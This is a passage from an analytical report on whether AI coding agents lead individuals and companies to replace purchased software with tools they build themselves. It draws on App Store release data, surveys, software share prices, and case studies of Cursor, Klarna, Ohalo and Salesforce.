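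DoiT's account doesn't mention any threat to replace Zendesk, and a customer that could leave altogether might have gotten a better deal. Still, the case shows a problem for anyone who builds a tool for part of a team and keeps the subscription for the rest. The formula for buying includes a monthly price, which the vendor can change once it sees how many seats the customer has dropped.

Published software prices show no general fall. Toolradar's *SaaS Price Changes Tracker 2026* had confirmed 47 price changes to software plans by early December 2026, of which 25 were increases (median 50 per cent) and 22 were cuts (median 47.5 per cent). Toolradar warns that the sample is small. List prices also leave out the discounts that large customers negotiate privately, where the effect of customers threatening to build their own software would most likely show.

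*Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation* (Barbarino, Diercks and Miran, 2026) shows that the official index of US consumer prices for this category fell by about 5 per cent a year for 25 years. The index then rose by roughly 20 per cent between November 2025 and March 2026, an annual rate of 73 per cent. *AI Buildout Adds to Fed's Inflation Concerns* (Hoenig, 2026) reports a record 17 per cent rise over the year to June.

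Part of that rise comes from flash drives, which the index also covers. Their prices rose by about 70 per cent as AI data centres bought up memory chips, and Barbarino and colleagues estimate that blank media account for between a tenth and a quarter of the index's increase. The index also makes no explicit allowance for quality, so it can treat a spreadsheet that now includes an AI assistant as the same product at a higher price. The index is a poor guide to what companies pay, but its rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents have already forced down software prices in general.

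One reason prices might rise is that AI features change the vendor's costs. Selling one more copy of ordinary software costs almost nothing, but Klein and Wieczorek (2026) note in *The Headless Firm* that an AI feature costs the vendor money each time somebody uses it. Vendors can lose money on heavy users who pay a flat subscription, so they have a reason to charge by use. That can suit a company with occasional users, but Forrester's *2026 H1 Enterprise Software Earnings Reveal A New Vendor Power Play* warns that vendors treat this year's usage as the minimum at the next renewal. Usage from an unmonitored trial can then become a permanent part of the bill. For a customer estimating costs over three years, *p* is becoming harder to predict while *B* is becoming easier to predict.

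### More software, and who gets paid for it

Optimists about the software industry expect cheap code to make people want far more software. In *Death of Software. Nah*, published by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Sinofsky (2026) argues that the world has nowhere near all the software it could use. He once ran Microsoft's Windows business and has watched several similar predictions of disruption fail. People expected the PC to replace the data centre, but both grew enormously. They expected online shopping to put Walmart out of business, but it is now a trillion-dollar retailer alongside Amazon. He also thinks nearly everyone who predicted complete disruption got the timing badly wrong.

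His own examples limit how much it should reassure vendors, because a market can grow while a particular seller disappears. The number of PCs rose from under 100 million to nearly a billion, yet Lotus, which had made the leading spreadsheet for them, is on his list of companies that didn't make it.

Karpathy's account of his growing demand for software has the same ambiguity. In the June post that Willison quotes, his examples include explainers, a test suite ten times larger, and a version of wandb made for a single project. No vendor would have sold him the first two. But wandb is a commercial service for tracking AI model training, so if he replaces it with his own version, the vendor's sales fall even as his demand for software grows.

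Whether total spending rises as software gets cheaper depends on how much more of it people commission. Suppose a firm used to commission one small tool a year for $10,000, and the price falls to $1,000. If it now commissions five, it gets more software for half the money. It would spend more than before only if it commissioned more than ten. Schieferdecker treats the question as unsettled, and adds that reliable data, checking and human judgement may become scarce while code is plentiful.

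Early evidence suggests that the supply of apps is growing faster than their use. Malo and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found more new applications across software marketplaces but no matching rise in total use. Marketplace data doesn't include tools that people build and keep to themselves, so total use of software may have risen more than the data shows, but those private tools bring app vendors no income.

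Duke, who runs the newsletter software company Buttondown, agrees with Sinofsky in *The death of software, the A24 of software* that there will be more software, but expects most of it to be worse. He compares it to streaming. There are more films and series than ever, but in his view their overall quality has fallen and the money has moved from the people who make them to platforms and investors. He thinks good work can still pay, and gives the example of the film studio A24, founded in 2012, which did well because so many forgettable films made its taste more valuable.

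If software goes the same way, a few app makers with loyal customers could charge more than they do now, while AI companies and hosts collect much of the money spent on other software. The fifty-person company could end up using more software than ever, including its own tracker and a dozen small tools it would never have bought, while the vendor of its old tracker would lose $27,000.

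## How many individuals build their own tools

Replacing a ten-dollar habit tracker can be worthwhile if upkeep takes less than ten minutes a month, but that doesn't show how many people have tried it. Discussions often mix up three quantities: the apps people publish, the tools they make for private use, and the apps they stop buying. Scheinfeldt's Swim Log is a private tool that did not cost any vendor a sale. A student who vibe-codes a habit tracker and sells it on the App Store adds to the number of published apps, but may never have paid for a habit tracker.

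### New apps in the App Store

Two research firms, Sensor Tower and Appfigures, count the new apps in Apple's App Store. The Information and TechSpot (2026) report Sensor Tower's figures, and Appfigures publishes its own in *The App Store Just Logged Its Biggest Release Year*.

| Period | Sensor Tower | Appfigures |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 890,000 | More than 1 million |
| Lowest year since | About 420,000 (2022) | 424,000 (2023) |
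| 2024 | About 460,000 | 448,000 |
| 2025 | Nearly 600,000 | 557,000 |
| First quarter of 2026, against a year earlier | Up 84% | Up 60% |

Sensor Tower's figure for 2024 is calculated from the 30 per cent rise it reports for 2025. The firms disagree about the size of the surge, but they agree that it followed a long decline. By Sensor Tower's count, developers added 235,800 apps in the first quarter of 2026 and almost 560,000 in the first half, which means about 320,000 in the second quarter. At that pace the store will gain more than a million apps this year and pass its 2016 record.

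Coding agents are the most likely cause, since the rise began in the year Claude Code and Codex came out. Appfigures also credits TikTok, where some small developers have found large audiences without buying ads, and subscriptions, which now earn money for small apps too. It is less clear who is publishing the apps. TechSpot attributes the surge mainly to people with little or no coding experience and calls most of the apps low-quality. *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store* (2026), from MacStories, which reviews apps, reports that experienced developers are also releasing apps more often, and that the apps developers send the site for review are hardly any worse than before. Both accounts could be right, because developers who write to a reviewer are probably more serious than most.

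The surge is good evidence that apps aren't dying out. Someone who publishes an app expects other people to download it instead of having an agent make one, and developers are publishing apps at a faster rate than at any time since 2016. But the surge is poor evidence about whether people are replacing apps with tools they build themselves. A tool that its owner keeps on a laptop isn't counted, and a new app that takes customers from an older one is ordinary competition. Some of the new apps may even be private tools that their makers published to avoid Apple's expiry dates.

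### Whether anyone uses the new apps

Releases doubled in the first half of 2026, but downloads from the App Store rose by only 2 per cent, according to Mendes (2026) in *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026*. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined where the extra work goes by studying more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They used Microsoft's records and public activity to find when each developer took up an AI tool, then compared each one with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Comparing them with apparent non-users from the same year would have been unreliable, because many of those probably used AI privately.

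Developers who had adopted every kind of AI coding tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. They made 2.8 times as many commits (saved batches of changes) and worked on 1.5 times as many projects. But they published only 1.3 times as many releases, which are versions packaged for other people to use.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage with a simple model. Each stage of the work needs both the output of the stage before, *c*, and human effort, *e*, such as reviewing the code. If both equal 1 before AI, the version that best fits their data on autocomplete is

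output = (0.75 × *c*⁻³ + 0.25 × *e*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If *c* grows without limit and people put in the same effort as before, the first term vanishes and output becomes 0.25^(−1/3), or about 1.59. Unlimited code would therefore raise the output of the next stage by only 59 per cent. The gain shrinks at every later stage, to about 9 per cent by release. Agents have produced a larger gain than that because they also help with the later stages.

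A person who makes a tool for private use can skip some of those stages, such as code review by others and public release. Private tools may therefore have multiplied much faster than published ones.

Demirer and colleagues also tracked four marketplaces. For three of them, they measured the total use that each month's new apps got in their first three months. They used downloads as the measure, except on the App Store, where they couldn't see downloads and used ratings instead.

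| Store | New apps a month | Share of new apps with almost no users |
|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000 to 50,000 from 2023 to early 2025, then about 100,000 by April 2026 | From 79% to 86% (fewer than 10 ratings) |
| Google Play | About 42,000 in January 2025, then about 60,000 at the end of the data | A smaller rise (no more than 100 downloads) |
| Chrome Web Store | About 5,000 in 2023, then about 13,000 at the end of the data | From 18% to 31% (fewer than 10 downloads) |

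The fourth, SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs, saw little change in new releases. The other three had many more new apps, but total use of those apps stayed flat or fell. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are worse or whether people don't find them, and they had barely a year of data from after coding agents arrived.

They also argue that the new apps don't match people's tastes any better, since a growing share fails to find even a small audience. This argument is weaker, because the number of apps that find an audience can grow even as their share falls. If monthly releases on the App Store went from 40,000 to 80,000 while the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79 to 86 per cent, the number with ten or more ratings would still rise from 8,400 to 11,200, so more people could have found something that suits them. This measure also counts an app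 that perfectly suits its maker and nobody else as a failure, even though suiting its maker is the whole point of a self-built tool.

### How many people say they have built something

The most direct evidence about private tools comes from surveys. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a poll of 1,082 adult US citizens in early April, 11 per cent of those asked said they had used AI to help with coding. Another 25 per cent would consider it, and 52 per cent would not. The 11 per cent includes professional programmers and students, but it may miss people who made something with an app builder and don't think of that as coding.

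All About Cookies' *Vibe Coding Statistics*, a survey of 1,000 American adults in May 2026, found that 57 per cent had heard of vibe coding and 13 per cent had tried it. Nine per cent had used AI to build apps, tools or workflows, but that may be a share of regular AI users rather than of all respondents. Base44, which sells an app builder, sponsored the survey.

The respondents came from Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in studies, and 83 per cent of them used AI at least weekly, compared with 39 per cent in YouGov's poll a month earlier. If the survey overstates vibe coding by the same proportion as it overstates AI use, about 6 per cent of Americans have tried it, rather than 13 per cent. This is a crude correction, but 6 per cent would still be around 16 million adults.

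Trying to build a tool also doesn't mean someone goes on to use it. Newton made three apps with Glaze and thinks only one does anything practical that the App Store couldn't already offer. Neither survey's published results cover whether people still used what they had made or whether it replaced something they paid for.

Many more people like the idea of building their own tools. In the Base44 survey, 59 per cent had an app, tool or website they wanted to build, and 80 per cent of those said they would build it if it didn't require technical skill. But tools that write all the code were already available, often with free plans, and 44 per cent of the respondents had heard of vibe coding but not tried it. All About Cookies blames a lack of awareness. It seems at least as likely that many people don't want an app enough to spend an evening making one.

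### Coding as a share of AI use

AI companies' own data covers far more people than any survey. UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that 4.2 per cent of messages in OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT concerned computer programming. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a total of about 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, so programming would account for roughly 750 million of them.

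The same paper cites Anthropic's finding that computer and mathematical tasks made up 35 per cent of conversations on Claude.ai in February 2026. But in a Pew survey that month, only 6 per cent of American adults had used Claude, compared with 44 per cent who had used ChatGPT (The Next Web, 2026).

Neither percentage can be converted into a number of tools, because one person may send two hundred messages to build a recipe app while another sends one to ask why a line of homework code doesn't run. The percentages are also becoming less useful as people move to coding agents. OpenAI (2026) leaves Codex out of its recent ChatGPT data and thinks Codex is probably drawing technical work away from ChatGPT, so coding could shrink as a share of ChatGPT use even as more people build tools.

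App builders such as Lovable and Replit know more, because they host what their users make. Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible items on four such services. That is a rough minimum, since a scan doesn't detect private projects, but many of the items are presumably abandoned experiments. The number of accounts wouldn't be a better guide, because opening one is free. A more useful figure would be how many people still open their tool, and still pay the builder, six months after making it. The closure of Mocha, Anything and Rocket fits a pattern of people trying a builder and leaving, but start-ups close for other reasons too.

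Using GitHub's internal records, which cover private work, Demirer and colleagues found that 24.2 per cent of the people using autonomous agents in November 2025 could be identified from public projects. Many of the others were probably working on their employers' code, not on tools of their own.

### Apps that people stop buying

Spending on apps has risen. Schwarzenbach's *App Store-Umsätze* (2026) puts worldwide revenue from apps other than games at $24.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026, 14.6 per cent more than a year earlier. 吳's *AI應用顛覆App市場生態 ChatGPT躍全球營收冠軍、手遊面臨挑戰* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, cites Sensor Tower figures for the third quarter, when in-app revenue, including games, rose 4.4 per cent to $45 billion and downloads rose 0.1 per cent to 37.6 billion.

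Revenue from utilities, which should be the easiest apps to replace, grew by 27 per cent. Revenue from generative AI apps grew by 103 per cent, and ChatGPT became the world's highest-earning app for the first time. So part of the growth comes from people paying for the assistants that are supposed to make other apps unnecessary.

Healthy revenue rules out a collapse, but millions of people could still have replaced subscriptions with tools they built themselves. To cut a $45 billion quarter by 1 per cent, 15 million people would each have to cancel a subscription costing ten dollars a month.

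Counting those cancellations would require data linking the tool a person built to the subscription they cancelled. A bank can see that someone stopped paying for a notes app but not why, while an AI company can see the request for a notes app but not the person's bank statement. The public data that Malo and colleagues assembled also lacks that link. Nobody can directly observe the subscriptions people would have taken out if they hadn't built something first. A researcher could get closer by following a few thousand volunteers for a year, recording their subscriptions and what they made, and asking them about each change.

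### Whether most people want to build anything

Jason Fried, who runs 37signals, the company behind the project-management app Basecamp, expects few people to build their own tools. In *A bespoke software revolution?*, he argues that the people excited about custom software are mostly people who make software, and that they hear mainly from one another. He thinks most other people tolerate computers and would prefer not to think about them. In his example, a three-person accounting firm overwhelmed by clients' paperwork wants the paperwork to go away, and a system of its own would be one more job. He argues that access to powerful tools won't turn most people into builders, because they just want the work done. He expects a few outliers to build real tools, nearly all of whom were already dabbling in software.

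Fried sells ready-made software to small businesses, so he has a stake in being right. But the best-known examples support him. Karpathy, Sloan and Meiklejohn are programmers, and Scheinfeldt had run software projects. People who write about their tools online are more technical than average, so these examples are a biased sample, but YouGov's finding that 52 per cent wouldn't consider using AI for coding does not come from that sample.

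Others compare software to houses and cars, which nearly everyone buys even though it is legal to build your own house and companies have sold car kits for decades. The comparison is weak because building software can take much less effort. A house takes land, materials and months of work, and a mistake can bring down a ceiling. Scheinfeldt made his swim log with a description and some folders, and would have lost an evening if it had failed.

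Booking travel may be a closer comparison. Few people ever wanted to be travel agents, but many began booking simple trips themselves once websites cut the job to ten minutes, because it had become easier than asking someone else.

Houses and cars are a better guide to upkeep. Many owners would happily hand that work to someone else, as the start-up did when it went back to Linear. Fried also makes this point, which is the stronger part of his case.

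People may also get custom software without deciding to build it. Another of Fried's examples is a haulage company with 40 trucks that wants better routes and doesn't want to hear about a new system. If its dispatcher gives an assistant the day's deliveries and asks for the routes, the assistant may write a program, run it and return a list for each driver. The program is custom software, but the dispatcher only asked for routes. Xie and Xie's traveller likewise wanted a hire car and got a screen. Both would probably answer no if a survey asked whether they had ever built a tool with AI.

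This answers Fried for jobs that start afresh each time. Delivery routes don't quite fit, because tomorrow's list depends on which deliveries failed today, and somebody has to notice if a truck goes to the wrong town. The assistant could keep those records and watch for such mistakes, but it would then be much like an app to the dispatcher, and the company would presumably pay for it every month.

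## Whether companies are replacing the software they buy

When someone replaces a notes app with a tool of their own, nobody else can see it. Companies leave more evidence because they sign contracts and answer surveys, and publicly traded vendors report their sales every quarter. In early 2026, investors acted without waiting for that evidence.

### The fall in software shares

Anthropic introduced Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, on 12 January 2026. On 30 January it added 11 free plug-ins, each for one kind of work, such as sales, customer support or legal review. According to *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI*, the S&P Software & Services Index, which includes Microsoft, Oracle and Salesforce, fell 4 per cent on 3 February, the $285 billion loss Kahn described. Shares in LegalZoom, which helps people prepare legal documents online, fell nearly 20 per cent.

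Between 12 January and 23 February the index lost 25 per cent. The next day Anthropic announced plug-ins that work through the products of Salesforce, Intuit, Docusign and others instead of bypassing them, and software shares recovered a little of the loss.

The plug-ins did office work directly rather than writing replacement apps, and investors were also worried that vendors would lose their lock-in. Many customers stay with a vendor because their staff don't want to learn new software, which matters much less if an agent operates it for them. So even if investors were right, worry about self-built tools explains only part of the fall.

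Kahn reports two objections. Vivek Arya, a senior analyst at Bank of America, called the selling "indiscriminate", "overblown" and "logically inconsistent". Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, told CNBC that "the markets got it wrong", because agents will use existing software to do their work. Huang's argument is plausible and fits Lemkin's experience, since his agents made Salesforce more important to his company. But it doesn't show how many seats a company would keep paying for.

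James Cortada, a historian of information technology who worked for years at IBM, thinks companies will replace their software more slowly than investors assumed. He told Kahn that companies took most of a decade to move from their own servers to the cloud, and that many still kept their most important data on machines they controlled.

Software shares kept falling into spring, losing more than 26 per cent from late January to their low in April (Jose, 2026, *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade*). By 6 October the sector had recovered to its highest level since November 2025 and was up 5 per cent for the year. Analysts had meanwhile raised their forecast for its 2026 earnings growth from 13.8 to 20.6 per cent.

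Technology shares then fell again in November, though chip makers fell most. *أسهم شركات البرمجيات تنجو من تراجع الذكاء الاصطناعي* (هيربرت, 2026), a Financial Times article in Arabic translation, reported on 26 November that software shares in the S&P 500 were on average slightly down for the year. Salesforce and Adobe had lost more than 30 per cent, and Intuit, which makes tax and accounting software, had lost 58 per cent, while the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had gained 72 and 89 per cent.

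Investors sold security shares, among others, in February after Anthropic released a tool for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. Security shares recovered as fear of AI-driven break-ins grew. Intuit's fall is harder to attribute to customers building their own software, since few would want to write their own tax rules. Investors may be more worried that an AI assistant will prepare people's tax returns.

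### What a share price records

A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn over many years, so it can fall sharply before any customer leaves. In a standard simple model, a share is worth next year's payout divided by the gap between the return investors want and the growth they expect. Suppose a software company will pay $10 a share next year, investors want 9 per cent, and they expect the payout to grow by 5 per cent a year indefinitely. The share is worth

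10 / (0.09 − 0.05) = $250

If investors now expect growth of 3.7 per cent, the same share is worth about $189, a quarter less, even though the company may have the same customers as the day before.

The recovery in software shares is equally weak evidence that customers are staying. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management told Jose that the real test for the shares could come in the second half of 2027, when more data centres might make AI coding a bigger threat to software vendors.

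### What companies report and what the statistics show

Malo and colleagues collected several measures of whether customers are moving from buying to building.

| Measure | Finding | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| McKinsey survey, May to June 2026, 1,719 responses from 97 countries | 32% said their organisation had decided against buying at least one product or feature because it could build it with coding agents | The money involved, and whether the tool worked or is still in use |
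| Stack Overflow survey, 2026, 13,338 respondents who build software in-house | 18.6% were replacing paid vendors | Tools made by people outside the developer community, and whether anyone cancelled a contract |
| US national accounts, 2022 to 2025 | Purchased packaged software rose from 46.3% to 49.6% of software investment, and in-house software fell from 14.0% to 13.3% | Extra tools made by the same staff, and everything since 2025 |
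| Installs through Homebrew, a program for adding software to Macs | Postman rose from 63,350 in 2019 to 139,258 in 2026, and its free rival Bruno from almost none to 75,820 | Who pays, who still uses the program, and everyone who installs it another way |

McKinsey's 32 per cent is the most direct evidence that coding agents are costing vendors sales. It may still represent very little money, because an organisation that skipped one small feature counts as much as one that rejected a million-dollar contract. Suppose each organisation considers 20 purchases in the period it has in mind and builds instead in 2 per cent of cases. About 33 per cent of organisations would then build instead at least once (1 − 0.98²⁰), which is close to McKinsey's result. The share of purchases replaced could also be much higher than 2 per cent, since an organisation that built ten tools counts only once.

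Among Stack Overflow respondents who build software in-house, 77.3 per cent write small scripts, 63.0 per cent make internal tools for their team and 18.6 per cent are replacing vendors. That last group is about 2,480 people, although several may have worked on the same replacement. The 18.6 per cent can't be compared with McKinsey's figure to show a trend, because the surveys had different respondents and different questions. It could also fall over time while replacements became more common, if script-writing grew faster.

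The national accounts seem to show companies shifting away from building their own software, but they would probably miss a shift toward it. The US government values in-house software by what companies pay their developers. If five developers cost a company $1 million a year and agents let them make fifty tools a year instead of five, the official figure is still $1 million. A finance manager who makes a tool in an afternoon adds nothing to it. The data also end in 2025, and Karpathy says coding agents began to work that December.

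Besides packaged and in-house software, the accounts include custom software, which companies commission from outside programmers. Its share of the total fell from 39.7 to 37.1 per cent, a bigger drop than in-house software had. Coding agents might be replacing contractors before they replace software vendors, if companies' own staff now do small jobs that used to be contracted out.

Figures from freelance marketplaces partly support this. Fiverr's active buyers fell by 21.9 per cent in a year, which its managers partly blamed on AI, and Upwork's active clients fell by 4.1 per cent. But both sites sell many other kinds of work, and the custom share could have fallen only because companies spent more on packaged products.

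Bruno is the clearest case of a cheaper alternative gaining ground. Programmers use it, like Postman, to send test requests to an API, and it has 54 per cent as many installs as Postman. But Bruno predates ChatGPT, and the people who install it are choosing a ready-made app that someone else maintains. Postman's installs also more than doubled over the same period. AppFlowy, an alternative to Notion, a program for notes and shared documents, has only 2.4 per cent as many installs as Notion, whose installs have risen about tenfold.

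Open-source alternatives to commercial software are becoming more numerous. Malo and colleagues chose 12 commercial products in advance, then used a search and automatic screening to find 575 open-source projects that do the same main task as one of them. Of these, 191 were started after February 2025. They include all six candidate alternatives to Screen Studio, a narrow screen-recording tool, which fits the idea that simple utilities are easiest to replace. None of the recent projects was an alternative to QuillBot, which rephrases text. People who have stopped paying for QuillBot may just be asking a chat assistant to rephrase text instead.

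Software vendors haven't cut many jobs overall. American software publishers employed 652,900 people in August 2026, close to their peak of 664,300 in November 2022.

### Companies that said they had replaced a vendor

In December 2025 Lee Robinson of Cursor, the AI code editor, wrote that his company had completely replaced Sanity, a paid system for managing website content. Cursor now keeps its web pages in git, a program developers use to track changes to code, and saves tens of thousands of dollars a year in fees. Knut Melvær of Sanity replied publicly that Sanity does things Cursor's setup can't easily match, such as helping people work together.

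*Investors Panic Over Agentic AI*, which reports the exchange, doesn't say how well the new arrangement has worked since. The cancellation is evidence that companies are replacing software they buy, because Cursor stopped paying for a product it had been using. But most of Cursor's staff presumably know how to use git, while a marketing team at a furniture company probably doesn't and might miss the screens it used for editing pages. Cursor also benefits from the story because it sells the kind of tool that was used to build the replacement.

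Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the most famous example. In August 2024 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told investors that Klarna had stopped using Salesforce and would also drop Workday, which sells personnel software. Many people concluded that AI had replaced both, but in March 2025 he explained that Klarna hadn't replaced its subscriptions with an AI model. It had combined data from many separate systems in an internal one that used a Neo4j database, and had built new interfaces for it with the help of AI tools. He doubted that most companies would do the same, and thought it more likely that a few software vendors would offer such a system to everyone else.

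Klarna left Salesforce and built software of its own, but AI was only part of the reason. Its main gain was having its data in one place, and it still depended on a database it had bought. A company with fewer engineers would find this much harder to copy.

Ohalo, a plant-breeding company, went back to buying software after building its own. Its chief executive, David Friedberg, was a guest on Salesforce's earnings call in August 2026. In Salesforce's transcript (2026), he says his company had spent months trying to adapt another vendor's customer-management system. He vibe-coded a replacement over a weekend, and then realised how much work maintenance, user accounts and security would take. He bought Salesforce instead, and one employee set it up in under a month using Claude and Cursor.

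Friedberg's story is convenient for Salesforce, which presumably wouldn't have invited a customer who had left. He is also a friend of its chief executive, Marc Benioff. But he also said that Ohalo had replaced all its industry-specific software with its own, which a software vendor wouldn't want to advertise. He argues that industry-specific products make every company in an industry work the same way, so none can stand out. Ohalo writes its own tools for breeding plants, finding farmers to sell to and choosing seeds for a particular field, and buys software that any company needs, such as messaging and customer records.

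Ohalo's choices fit Coase's test, since it makes the tools most specific to its business. Those choices are bad news for vendors that serve a single industry, including some that might have expected their specialised knowledge to protect them. Coding agents also helped Salesforce win Ohalo as a customer, because they made it much easier for Ohalo to leave Salesforce's rival.

### Renewals and growth at Salesforce

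Salesforce is a good company to watch because investors feared for it and its main product is the kind of app that Lloyd called a sophisticated interface on top of a database. If many companies were replacing that product, Salesforce's renewal rate should fall. The renewal rate is the share of customers, or of their spending, that a company keeps from one period to the next.

Benioff said in August that attrition, the share that leaves, was "near its lowest level ever", but he gave no percentage. He also said that customers were signing longer contracts and that seats had grown over the year in the company's sales and customer-service products and in Slack, which it owns. Salesforce attributed its growth that quarter mainly to new customers, upgrades and additional subscriptions, with little help from higher prices. A vendor can hide a loss of users for a while by charging the remaining ones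 more.

Salesforce's latest results are good, but acquisitions account for part of the growth. Revenue rose 13 per cent to $11.63 billion in the quarter to 31 October, according to Wheatley (2026) in *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*. Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026) attributes $470 million of the revenue to Informatica, a data-management company that Salesforce bought in November 2025. Without Informatica, revenue grew by 8 or 9 per cent, and other recent acquisitions probably supplied some of that.

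Salesforce's shares fell by more than 10 per cent in after-hours trading after it forecast growth of 8 to 10 per cent for the current quarter. The apparent slowdown is largely because Informatica was already part of the company for most of the same quarter a year earlier. But analysts knew this and had still expected more revenue than Salesforce forecast.

Some of Salesforce's products are doing worse than others. CRN's *Salesforce Q1 FY2027 Earnings* reports that earlier in the year the company predicted "ongoing weakness" in its products for marketing and online shops. By August it saw early signs of recovery in marketing but thought it too soon to call them a trend. Neither source gives self-built tools as a cause of the weakness.

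The best evidence in Salesforce's favour may be its list of customers. Benioff said that nine of the top ten AI companies use Salesforce and Slack, and that those nine spend 435 per cent more than a year earlier. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had imagined an app made for a single meeting that costs a few cents, described his company as a big user of Salesforce on the day the two companies announced a joint product. AI companies evidently have plenty of coding agents, so if any companies could build their own customer records system, these could. They may be growing too fast to bother.

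Low attrition can hide lost business. Attrition figures leave out companies that would have signed up but built a tool instead, and those are the purchases McKinsey asked about. Contracts also delay departures. If customers had three-year contracts ending at evenly spread dates, and 6 per cent of them decided today to leave at the next opportunity, only about 2 per cent of all customers would leave in the first year. The longer contracts that Benioff cited as reassurance would lengthen this delay, although customers who planned to build their own system soon would be unlikely to sign them.

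### Other reasons for seats to fall

If a vendor starts losing seats, self-built tools may not be the cause. Suppose a company has 200 customer-support staff and pays $100 a month for each person's seat in a program that records customer enquiries.

| What happens | Seats | Where the records are | What else would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company builds its own program | 200 to 0 | In the company's own system | The contract ends, but the staff remain |
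| The company cuts 60 jobs in a bad year | 200 to 140 | With the vendor | Seats return if the company hires again |
| Agents answer half the enquiries | 200 to 100 | With the vendor | Agents' use of the program rises as seats fall |

Only the first row is a case of replacement. The seat count alone might not distinguish it from the other rows, especially if the company built its own program for just one team. DoiT, for example, gave up over a third of its Zendesk seats after automating support work, but it kept Zendesk. Klarna's workforce shrank from about 5,500 at the end of 2022 to about 3,400 two years later, so it would have needed fewer seats even if it had kept every vendor.

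The third row is the outcome Huang expects, and there are signs of it at Salesforce. Benioff reported that agents' use of the platform had risen sixfold, counting requests through MCP and typed commands. In December the company announced a plug-in that lets people work with their Salesforce records from ChatGPT, after similar links to Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. According to Wheatley, Salesforce's product marketing chief told reporters at a briefing that a company's existing permissions and workflows carry over. People can then go weeks without opening a Salesforce screen, as Lloyd's staff do with their hiring platform, while their employer keeps paying for the underlying records and rules.

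A vendor in this position needs another way to charge. CRN Asia's *Salesforce Q3 earnings* (2025) describes Salesforce selling its AI products by the seat, by the conversation, and through credits that customers spend as they go. The credits appealed to companies whose staff numbers go up and down. In the example, losing 100 seats costs the vendor $10,000 a month. At ten cents per agent action, the vendor would need 100,000 actions a month to make up the loss, or 1,000 for each lost seat.

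Salesforce hasn't faced that test yet, because its number of seats is still growing. Its AI agent product, Agentforce, was bringing in about $1.5 billion a year by August, roughly 3 per cent of the revenue the company expects this year. If its customers cut their support staff quickly, usage charges would have to grow very fast to replace the lost seat revenue, even if no customer built its own software.
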